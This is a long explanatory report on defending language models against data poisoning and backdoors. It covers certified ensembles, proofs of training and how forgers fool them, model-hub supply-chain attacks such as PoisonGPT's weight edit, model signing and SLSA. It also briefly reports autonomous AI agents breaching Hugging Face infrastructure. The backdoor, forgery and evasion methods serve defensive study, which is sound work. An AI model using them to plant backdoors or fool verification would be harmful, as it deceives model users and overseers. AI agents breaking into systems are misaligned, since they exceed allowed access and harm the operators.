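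In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to choose among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 adapters. For the median test request, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. This is close to the theoretical maximum for 500 adapters. Since altering an example counts as both a removal and an addition, 125 altered examples could be enough.

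The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Training took under two hours on one graphics processor, but running the adapters one after another increased the time to answer a request from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Adapting only the last three layers made answering about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

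Longer answers were much harder to protect. In a second experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preferences among 20 models and certified the answers of three chat systems with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Against one changed example, the certified part of an answer averaged about 6 tokens, or 8 with a run-off vote. Against nine changed examples, plain voting certified the first token for only 10% to 46% of prompts, and the run-off raised this to between 42% and 62%.

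The validity results look better. An attacker who changed one example could not complete a specified harmful answer within the first 20 to 25 tokens on average, and an attacker who changed nine could not do so within the first 8 or 9. But each test covered only one exact wording, so an attacker might still have been able to produce the same advice in different words.

A collective certificate gives stronger results by considering many prompts together, because an attacker has to use the same poison for all of them, and examples that flip the answer to one prompt may not flip the answer to another. For batches of 100 prompts, such certificates guaranteed that the first token was safe from a harmful change in at least 92% of cases, even with nine changed examples. They guarantee a minimum number of safe prompts in the batch but don't identify which ones are safe.

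These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. The models in each ensemble start from the same pretrained model, so if that model already has a backdoor, they may all vote for the planted answer. That unanimous vote would then receive the largest possible certificate. Ghitu and Wicker also list triggered backdoors as an open problem. The voting proof applies to any prompt, including one with a trigger, but their certified results don't show how often a triggered prompt would have a wide enough margin.

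### The cost for a large language model

To cover pretraining, a developer would have to split the pretraining data as well. Tolerating 250 inserted documents takes at least 501 models, even if every model votes the same way. Splitting the training data of the largest model in the 250-document experiments 501 ways would leave about 520 million tokens in each part. At the same ratio of data to parameters, that is enough for a model of only 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

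The developer could keep all 501 models at 13 billion parameters without using more computing power for training, since each training token would still go through only one model. But each model would be trained on far too little text. Storing the models at two bytes per weight would take about 13 terabytes, and generating each token would require running all 501.

The other methods currently scale no better. Smoothing also needs an ensemble, and Rose and Oprea trained at least 1,000 models even for small images. The compute needed to track intervals is manageable, but the intervals would probably become too wide to certify anything long before the end of pretraining. Exact certification needs a separate variable for every weight at every training step, so a 13-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 steps would need 1.3 quadrillion variables for its weights alone.

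However, DPA's budget is probably far too pessimistic. The proof assumes that one bad document is enough to compromise a model, but in the pretraining experiments even 100 documents failed to plant a backdoor. Ghitu and Wicker also found that voting helped well beyond what they could certify. When they poisoned 10% of the preference data, a planted bias about Tesla appeared in 48.9% of a single model's answers, but in only 5.73% of the answers from an ensemble of 20.

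If corrupting one of the 501 pretrained models took 100 documents, an attacker would need about 25,000 to control a majority. Splitting the data by source instead of by document could make the attack harder still, because everything from one website would go to a single model. But nobody has proved that corrupting a model takes that many documents, and a certificate based on that assumption would be valid only if the assumption held for every kind of poison, including kinds nobody has tried.

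## Proving which data and code produced a model

A poisoning certificate holds only if the developer trained the model as described, and a buyer usually has to take the developer's word for that. A proof of training would give the buyer evidence for this claim:

W = Train(C, D, s)

Here W is the finished set of weights, C is the training code with all its settings, D is the dataset, and s is the set of random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the data. If the claim is true, nobody added data beyond D or edited the weights, except through the code in C. This would rule out backdoors that leave no trace in the training data, such as those made by editing a few weights directly.

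### Fixing the data in advance

The developer first has to fix D, so that nobody can swap it for a cleaner dataset later. The developer can do this by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short value computed from the data. The commitment should be binding, meaning the developer cannot find other data that match it, and hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the data. A hash such as SHA-256 is binding, and mixing a secret random string into the input also makes it hiding in practice.

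A Merkle tree lets the developer commit to many files with one hash and later reveal only some of them. With four files, it works as follows:

1. Hash each file to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. Hash these values in pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄).
3. Hash the two results to get the root, R = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), and publish R.

To show that file 3 belongs to the dataset, the developer reveals file 3, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes file 3 to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and checks that the result equals R. Changing one character in any of the files would change R. For a dataset of 260 million documents, each revealed document needs only 28 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

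The developer can commit to code and starting weights in the same way. But a commitment does not show that the developer trained on the committed data, since a dishonest developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on a poisoned one.

### Rerunning part of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking a training run by repeating parts of it. They wanted to settle disputes over stolen models and to check work done by hired computers. The trainer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every k steps and records which examples each step used. The verifier then does the following:

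1. Load a checkpoint, Wₜ.
2. Run the next k steps with the recorded examples and settings.
3. Measure the distance between the resulting weights and the saved checkpoint Wₜ₊ₖ.
4. Accept this part of the run if the distance is below a tolerance δ.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as training, so the verifier checks only parts of it. Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes to the weights in each pass through the data, because they expected made-up checkpoints to contain large jumps. They also argued that working backwards from finished weights to a plausible training history takes at least as much computation as training.

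The verifier needs a tolerance because two honest runs rarely match exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. As Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, machine-learning software often tests several ways of doing a calculation on the chip it is using and picks the fastest. This choice can change the order of additions and therefore the final weights.

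Forgers can exploit that tolerance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, altered training examples until they seemed to lead to a given set of weights, much as an attacker alters a picture to fool a classifier. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this works only if the verifier allows widely spaced checkpoints and a loose tolerance. They also described a simpler forgery that needs almost no computation. The forger invents a series of checkpoints that move from random weights to the stolen ones in tiny steps, and reports a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats a step, the weights barely move, just as in the forged record, so the difference between the two results stays below δ whatever data the forger listed.

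If the verifier checks only the largest changes, a forger can also include a few genuine large steps so that the invented ones go unchecked. A much smaller δ would catch more forgeries but also reject honest trainers. Fang and colleagues conclude that making this kind of check provably robust requires a better understanding of how training works.

Unlike these forgers, who had stolen a model and had no real training history to show, a developer who planted a backdoor has one and would rather hide a small part of it. The developer could replace the poisoned batches with clean ones that change the weights in almost the same way. Suliman and colleagues tested published methods for making such replacements on several types of network. The weights computed from forged batches differed from the recorded weights far more than those from honest reruns did, often by several orders of magnitude. A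 verifier who first measures how much honest reruns differ can therefore set a tolerance that catches these attacks. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a valid batch with exactly the same effect is computationally infeasible, but have not proved it.

### Checking the reported training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a protocol for checking what data a model was trained on when the trainer may lie about it and can use any realistic amount of computing power to do so. The trainer gives the verifier the dataset, code, settings and checkpoints, which the verifier must keep confidential.

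The protocol takes the random seed from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

The dᵢ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks, which lets them run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the trainer later changes a single character in the reported dataset, the seed and the whole order change, and the new order no longer matches the checkpoints. The trainer also cannot design an example to push the weights in a chosen direction, because they have to fix the examples before they know what the weights will be when each one is used.

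To check that the model really trained on the reported examples, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a language model briefly does better on text it has just seen. They measure this memorisation for an example d and weights W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. In an invented case, the average held-out loss is 3.20 before a stretch of training and 3.19 after it, while the loss on one example falls from 3.20 to 3.05. M then rises from 0 to 0.14. If the trainer reported the data truthfully, M should jump for most examples at the checkpoint right after the model trained on them.

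The verifier can use the same measure to limit how much reported data the trainer could have left out. The verifier finds the 10th percentile of jumps among held-out examples and counts how many reported examples fall below it. Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below that level. If 4% of all reported examples do, the trainer can have skipped at most about 40% of the reported examples.

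Choi and colleagues tested the protocol mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They simulated four kinds of false report:

| False report | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Joining the checkpoints of two separate runs | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
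| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | No jump in memorisation for the data reported there |
| Leaving out 5%, 50% or 95% of the reported data | Too many examples with a low jump in memorisation |
| Secretly adding data to one stretch of 1,000 steps | An unusually large change in the weights, which a rerun confirmed |

The memorisation tests used only 1% of the data, and Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% as much computation as training. Reruns take additional computation and require the verifier to have suitable hardware. The memorisation effect also appeared in the Pythia models, more clearly at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million.

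Secret additions are the hardest to catch, because the verifier cannot test for memorisation of text they have never seen. The additions the researchers caught were also large. One was about 25 million tokens of computer code, which made up 5% of the data in a stretch of 1,000 steps. The 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments described earlier together contained less text than one of GPT-2's 18,000 batches. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot yet detect backdoors inserted by adding a little data or making small changes to the weights. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the training data in advance.

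### Proofs that keep the data and weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that the trainer carried out the stated steps on the committed data, without revealing the data or the weights. Unlike a spot check, it detects almost any departure from those steps.

The trainer first turns a training step into additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a very large prime. The trainer then encodes the numbers as polynomials, and the verifier checks an equation between them at random points instead of repeating the calculations. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points. With about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, a false calculation has practically no chance of passing. For functions that don't reduce easily to additions and multiplications, such as exponentials, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

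*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early systems covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) describe in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, handles VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters. After each training step, the trainer commits to the new weights and extends the proof to cover that step and all earlier ones. Proving one step on a batch of 16 examples takes 15 minutes. The proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps it covers.

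The verifier can therefore check the proof easily, but the trainer takes a long time to produce it. One pass through the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 takes 3,125 steps of this size, which would take about 33 days to prove. Other designs are much faster per step. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) reported less than a second per step for an eight-layer network, also with 10 million parameters. But Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that in systems that prove the entire training process, the trainer's work still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

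The largest models with a proved training step have 13 billion parameters, but the proofs cover only the training of an adapter, with the base model's weights fixed. In *VeriLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved single fine-tuning steps, each on one training example, for six language models. Proving a step on one A100 graphics processor took from 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model to 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Committing to the weights took another 156 to 554 seconds, and checking a proof took less than 4 seconds.

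An ordinary step on the 3-billion-parameter model took 0.89 seconds, and proving it took about 137 times as long. Liao and colleagues describe the slowdown as about three orders of magnitude, which is more than their figures for this model support. Even so, proving 10,000 such steps on the largest model would take about 29 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a shorter proving time of 16.8 seconds per step for small adapters and passages of 2,048 tokens.

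Proving pretraining would be far more expensive because every weight changes and the run is much longer. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost around $50 trillion. The paper also notes that these proofs cover whole-number approximations of graphics processors' calculations. The proved weights may therefore differ from those of an ordinary run, and a buyer has to make sure to use the proved ones.

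*zkLLMPoT: Efficient Zero Knowledge Proof of Training for Large Language Models* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove a model's test result, not its training as the title suggests. The researchers consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model. In their method, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks test passages, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. This order prevents the developer from training the model to do well on those passages. The researchers report a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, but they calculated it by adding up measurements of separate operations on artificial data. The method can reveal a backdoor only if the auditor's passages happen to contain the trigger.

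A proof can also cover a property of the training method, such as differential privacy. A buyer normally cannot tell whether a developer who claims differential privacy clipped the gradients and added the noise, but a system called Confidential-DPproof can prove that the developer did. According to Liang and colleagues, the proof took about 100 hours for a logistic regression with 41,000 parameters.

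### Checking a random selection of steps

Some earlier systems, including VeriML, save work by proving only randomly chosen training steps. The trainer commits to the weights after every step before learning which ones the verifier will pick. This works well against a trainer who falsified many steps. If 250 steps out of 100,000 are false, checking about 1,200 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a trainer who edits the weights by hand once, between two steps, falsifies only a single step. The verifier would then have to check 95,000 steps for the same chance of finding it.

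Such checks also need a record of the weights at every step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. Keeping all 100,000 steps of a run would take 81 petabytes, but the trainer could store fewer checkpoints if it can recreate the rest exactly from those.

### Making reruns match exactly

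If an honest rerun always produced exactly the same weights, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero, and forgeries that depend on rounding errors would fail. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports identical weights on three models of Nvidia graphics processor. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final result needs and rounds after intermediate steps, which removes most of the differences between chips.

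Rounding alone fails when a value lies close to a boundary. If one chip gets 0.1249 and another gets 0.1251, rounding to two decimals gives 0.12 and 0.13. The trainer therefore records which way they rounded such borderline values, and the auditor rounds the same way. Srivastava and colleagues reproduced training and fine-tuning exactly for ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million parameters, and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

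This approach takes much less time and storage than cryptographic proofs, but the auditor has to repeat the training to detect an error. The two sides then locate it by comparing hashes of their checkpoints, starting in the middle of the run and halving the search range each time. In a run of 100,000 steps, they would find the first step on which they disagree after about 17 comparisons, and a judge would then have to repeat only that step.

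Repeating a training run exactly is simpler if the auditor has the same hardware as the trainer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead of making training repeatable at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 processors, mostly from one part of the attention calculation. Exact repetition is harder for very large models because developers often split single layers across several chips, which must then add up their partial results. Existing settings that make these additions repeatable cut the speed of communication between the chips by 64% to 89%.

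### Attestation by secure hardware

A trainer can also run the training job inside secure hardware, often called a trusted execution environment. The processor isolates the job from the machine's owner and computes a hash of the code it loads. After the run, it uses a key stored in the chip to sign a statement that links this hash to the hashes of the data, the seed and the finished weights. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature. The trainer doesn't have to prove every multiplication, and most of the overhead comes from encrypting data as it moves between parts of the system.

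The evidence is trustworthy only if the chip keeps its signing key secret. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the keys that Intel's SGX processors used to sign such statements. Anyone with one of these keys can sign a statement describing a training run that never took place. A trainer is a more dangerous attacker than an outsider on the internet because they have unlimited physical access to their own machines.

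Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also object that only a few companies make these chips, so countries that distrust one another might not accept the statements as proof. They add that designing, certifying and installing chips made specifically for verification would take six to ten years.

They propose a combination of methods instead, which nobody has built yet. The trainer first publishes commitments to the model design, the data and the starting weights, then hashes of intermediate results during training. Auditors install devices that record the traffic between machines. Without this independent record, a trainer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never happened. An auditor later picks steps at random, and the trainer must prove that the committed data and weights produced both the hashes and the recorded traffic.

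Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the cost of producing the proofs, and that a working version would take around three years to develop. Their design doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Both are common in the most advanced systems.

### Honest training on bad inputs

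Even a perfect proof of W = Train(C, D, s) would not show that C, D and s are free of tampering. If D contains 250 poisoned documents, the proof confirms that the model trained on them. The commitment is still useful if somebody identifies a poisoned document later, because the developer can use the Merkle tree to show that it was in the dataset. If the developer sorted the hashes before building the tree, they can also show that a document was absent by revealing two neighbouring hashes that its hash would have to lie between.

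The code can also hide an attack. If a line in C changes a few weights at the end of the run, the proof is still valid, and somebody has to read the code to notice that line. Fine-tuning also takes a base model as input, and the VeriLoRA proofs would be equally valid for an adapter trained on a backdoored base model.

Random seeds matter because a trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed for networks with a fixed random layer. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a trainer removed data from a model, also treats control over random batch selection as a way to forge training records.

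The data-derived seed of Choi and colleagues largely prevents the first kind of attack. If the backdoor needs 100 random numbers to fit a secret pattern, and each has a 10% chance of fitting, a given seed would work with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But the trainer can still choose among about 4.3 billion values of r, and get even more options by making harmless changes to the data, which is enough for a less demanding goal. For example, a trainer who wants three particular documents to appear in the last 1% of the run, where the model has less time to forget them, would need about a million attempts. Each attempt requires only a new shuffle of the data, not a new training run.

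The seed should therefore come from a source that the trainer does not control, and only after the trainer has committed to the data and the code. One option is a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers at fixed times. Another is for the trainer and the verifier to create the seed together:

1. The trainer publishes commitments to the data, the code and a secret random number a.
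2. The verifier announces a random number b.
3. The trainer reveals a, and both sides compute the seed H(a, b).
4. A public algorithm derives every random number in the run from that seed, and the proof of training covers this step too.

Neither side can steer the seed, because the trainer fixes a before seeing b, and the verifier picks b without knowing a. However, a trainer who dislikes the seed could falsely claim that the run crashed and ask for a new one. The verifier can't forbid restarts, because large runs do sometimes crash. But if the public record lists every attempt, the verifier can ask the trainer to explain the restarts, and a trainer who restarts ten times has had only eleven seeds to choose from.

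## The model supply chain in practice: incidents, signatures and rules

Proofs of training are still experimental, so most people who download a model rely on the publisher's name, the hub's malware scan and sometimes a file hash. Attackers have already got past the first two. In the best-documented attacks, they used ordinary malware to reach people's computers and passwords, and did not change what the models had learned.

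### Attacks on code and identity

In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. The PyTorch project, which develops a popular library for training neural networks, already distributed a package with that name from its own index as part of its nightly builds (daily test versions). Python's installer gave PyPI precedence, so anyone who used it to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package.

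The package contained a program that collected environment variables, keys for accessing other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to an outside server. It ran only if someone's code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. To prevent a repeat, the project replaced the dependency with one under a new name and registered a dummy package on PyPI. The package's creator denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), but had not asked users for permission to take their files.

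Model files can carry malicious code too. Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding them, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Opening a malicious pickle file can therefore start a program before the model processes any input.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two such files on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, describes the payload as a reverse shell that connects to a fixed address and lets an outsider type commands. It is unclear whether the uploader meant to attack anyone. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, missed the files because they were deliberately broken so that loading failed after the malicious instruction. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* explains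 that Picklescan reported an error at the broken instruction but did not flag the dangerous function before it. Python runs the instructions in order, so the payload ran before loading failed.

Hugging Face removed the files within 24 hours of the report and improved the scanner. But Picklescan works from a blacklist of dangerous functions, and ReversingLabs notes that researchers at another company, Checkmarx, had found functions missing from the blacklist that could run code.

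The safetensors format is safer because its files hold only numbers and a description of their layout, so loading one doesn't run an attacker's code. Starting with a version released in early 2025, PyTorch also blocks model files from running arbitrary functions unless the user allows it. Neither change affects backdoors, because a backdoor is stored in the network's numbers and works just as well from a safetensors file.

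A safe weight format also does not protect a user who runs a separate program that comes with the model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but added an instruction to run loader.py or start.bat. The loader printed fake training output, then called a function with a name that suggested it verified a checksum. The function actually turned off a security check and fetched a command from a public website. On Windows, that command installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

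The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. Popularity on a hub is therefore poor evidence that a model is genuine. A hash of the repository would also have had limited value, because the attackers could replace the command on the outside website without changing any file on the hub.

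Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* had already described Hugging Face accounts that impersonated known organisations by using their names or very similar ones.

### Attacks on training and data

The ByteDance case mentioned earlier is the best-known report of interference with training itself. In October 2024, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research team's training jobs. It denied any effect on its commercial models and said online claims that the damage involved 8,000 processors and tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated. The reports describe disruption and do not mention a backdoor.

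Some groups have also tried to influence models through public text. ExecutiveGov, a news site for US government contractors, cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. Follow-up research found that popular chatbots cited domains linked to the network. But a chatbot can find a page through web search while answering, so a citation does not show that the text changed the model's weights. As far as anyone has reported, the campaign also did not use a trigger.

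In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It was firmer about the company's own container images and published packages, which it said were "verified clean". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the statement about models. In August, Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) added that Hugging Face had found no unauthorised software change that shipped, but cautioned that this did not show the agents lacked write access.

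### Demonstrations by researchers

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin showed in *PoisonGPT* how easily someone could distribute a model with altered weights. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but did not reveal that they had altered the model. Hugging Face disabled the repository after they made the experiment public.

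They edited the model with a published method called ROME, which changes a single matrix of weights W:

W′ = W + u vᵀ

If k is the list of internal values that enters this part of the network, the edit changes the output by u multiplied by the number v·k. ROME sets v so that v·k is large when the model processes the chosen subject, here the first man to land on the moon, and close to zero for most other subjects. It sets u to push the answer towards Gagarin. A checker who compared the weights with those of the original model would find this change immediately.

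On ToxiGen, a test of how models handle hateful language, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits. The result is weak support for that conclusion because ToxiGen has no questions about the moon landing, but it does show that a benchmark cannot reveal a change to something it never tests. Huynh and Hardouin's company, Mithril Security, was about to launch a product for proving where models come from, so it had a commercial interest in the problem.

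The false name in *PoisonGPT* was a misspelling, which a careful user could notice. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that an attacker could take over the correct name. Hugging Face model names have the form author/model. If an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register its name and upload a model under the old address.

If the original model disappeared along with the account, programs that use it stop working, which gives the people running them some warning. They get no such warning if the organisation first transferred the model to a new owner, as might happen after a takeover, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one and the programs keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect ends and the same requests fetch the attacker's model.

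Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found abandoned names among the models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry offered for deployment. They registered one name from each catalogue and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When they deployed the model through the cloud service, they gained access to the environment that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names that could be registered again. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models whose authors have gone and blocks their deployment.

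The table sets out what each case targeted and a check that would probably have caught it.

| Case | Kind | What was attacked | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Attack | Code, through a duplicate package name | Compare the package's hash with PyTorch's own |
| Broken pickle files, 2025 | Attack or trial run | Code in a model file | Refuse file formats that can run code |
| Fake OpenAI repository, 2026 | Attack | Identity and code | Follow the link from OpenAI's own site |
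| ByteDance, 2024 | Insider sabotage | Training code | Have a second person review code changes |
| Pravda network | Influence campaign | Data | Filter the data by source |
| *PoisonGPT*, 2023 | Demonstration | Weights and identity | Compare the files with EleutherAI's |
| Abandoned names, 2025 | Demonstration | Identity | Request an exact version, not just a name |

A user requests an exact version by giving the hash of a commit, which is a saved state of the repository. If an attacker has replaced the repository, that commit no longer exists and the download fails. None of the checks in the table requires a search for triggers. But the researchers who took over abandoned names could have uploaded a backdoored network instead of a reverse shell, and a malware scanner would not have detected it.

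### Why so few reports prove so little

The public record contains no confirmed case of an attacker planting a learned backdoor in a widely used model. The TrojAI evaluators found no coordinated attack when they scanned public repositories, and Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited expired domains.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. A backdoor produces a wrong answer on a few inputs, which looks like an ordinary mistake, so the victim has less reason to look for a cause than after a password theft, which tends to lead to stolen money. Hubs routinely scan for malware, but scanning for learned triggers is still mostly a research activity. Someone who does find a working trigger may be unable to prove that anybody planted it, and a company that finds one in its own model has good commercial reasons to retrain the model quietly.

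Suppose 50 widely used models have backdoors and each has a 1% chance of being discovered and reported. The chance of no reports would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If each had a 20% chance, the chance of no reports would be about one in 70,000. The lack of reports is therefore informative only if discovery is fairly likely, and nobody has measured how likely it is.

A better reason to think learned backdoors are rare is that most criminals have easier options. The fake OpenAI repository could steal passwords from anyone who ran its loader, and its makers did not need to train anything. A backdoor takes longer to prepare and is useful only if the victim deploys the model where the attacker can reach it. This argument applies less to a government that is willing to wait or an employee who already has access.

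### Signing a model

A digital signature would help with most of the identity problems above. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a tool for signing models and a specification for the format of the signature. The tool can use Sigstore, a free public service that was built for signing software. Signing and checking a model with Sigstore works as follows:

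1. Hash each file. The publisher computes a SHA-256 hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and any code.
2. Make a list. The tool writes the name and hash of every file into a manifest.
3. Sign the list. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address. Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new signing key to that account for about ten minutes. The publisher signs the manifest and throws the key away, so there is no long-lived key for anyone to steal.
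4. Log the signature. Sigstore records it in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. The log is a Merkle tree, like the dataset commitments described earlier, so removing an entry would change the root.
5. Verify before loading. The user specifies whose signature to expect. The tool checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. It rejects the model if a file has changed, is missing or was not on the list.

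The user has to verify the model before loading it because a malicious pickle file runs its harmful code when it is loaded. The specification also supports ordinary long-term keys and company certificates for organisations that do not want to use a public log.

The signature shows that whoever controlled a particular account released these exact files, but not that the model is harmless. If EleutherAI had signed GPT-J-6B, a user who checked for EleutherAI's signature would have rejected the altered copy. But "EleuterAI" could have signed its own upload, and a user who only checked for some valid signature would have accepted it. A developer who plants a backdoor can also sign the resulting model, and that signature would be valid too.

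An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can also produce a valid signature. The public log lets the publisher notice a signature it did not make, but only if somebody monitors the log. If a developer finds a backdoor and releases a repaired model, the signature on the old version remains valid, so an attacker could keep offering the backdoored version to users who do not check for the latest one.

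Signatures also stop matching when somebody converts a model. Many people run compressed versions that volunteers made from the original weights, and every byte of those files may differ from what the developer signed. The volunteer can sign the new files, but users then have to trust the volunteer as well. Attackers seem to have noticed the demand for converted models. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same malicious loader, and five had names that advertised GGUF, a format popular for running models on home computers.

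Adoption of model signing is uneven. The chip maker Nvidia has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, though signatures protect only users who check them. In the same year, Saraf and Balassiano found cloud catalogues and thousands of projects that identified models by name alone.

### Recording how a model was built

A signature on a finished model does not show how the publisher made it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how software was built, and its build levels depend on how hard the record is to forge.

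At level 1, the producer supplies a record of the build process and its inputs, but could make it up. At level 2, the build runs on a hosted service that creates and signs the record, so any later change to the record invalidates the signature. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents the build's own code from accessing the signing key. A dishonest developer would then have to break into the service to forge a record.

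An installer that required a SLSA level 2 record from PyTorch's build service would have rejected the torchtriton package that a stranger had uploaded. The build levels would not have stopped the ByteDance intern, because a build service runs whatever code an authorised employee submits. SLSA's newer source levels address this, and the highest requires a second person to review each change.

Applying SLSA to a model means treating the training run as the build, and the datasets and often a base model as inputs. SLSA fits training poorly in two ways. Software builds usually take minutes on a standard service, whereas a large training run can last months on the developer's own machines, with restarts and manual adjustments. SLSA also requires only a best effort at listing every dependency, even at level 3. An incomplete list may matter more for a model than for ordinary software, because a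 few unlisted training documents could contain the whole attack.

A complete level 3 record would support much the same claim as a proof of training, namely that the stated data and code produced the weights. But the buyer would have to trust the company that runs the build service rather than the mathematics of a cryptographic proof.

### Bills of materials and dataset records

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. Software companies use two main formats. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added separate profiles for models and datasets in 2024. An entry can give a model's supplier, version, file hashes, training data, test results and known limitations. SPDX can also record that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset.

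These lists are most useful after somebody discovers a problem. Suppose a hospital runs 40 programs, three of which contain models trained on dataset D. If researchers find poison in D, the hospital can identify the three programs with one search if it has good bills of materials. Otherwise, it has to write to every supplier, and some suppliers may not know which datasets their own suppliers used.

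But the supplier writes the list and can leave things out, by mistake or on purpose. A signature shows who made the claims, so a customer can hold the supplier to them, but the claims may still be false. For this reason, Huynh and Hardouin wanted secure hardware to tie a model's weights to its data and code, as in the attestation methods of the previous section.

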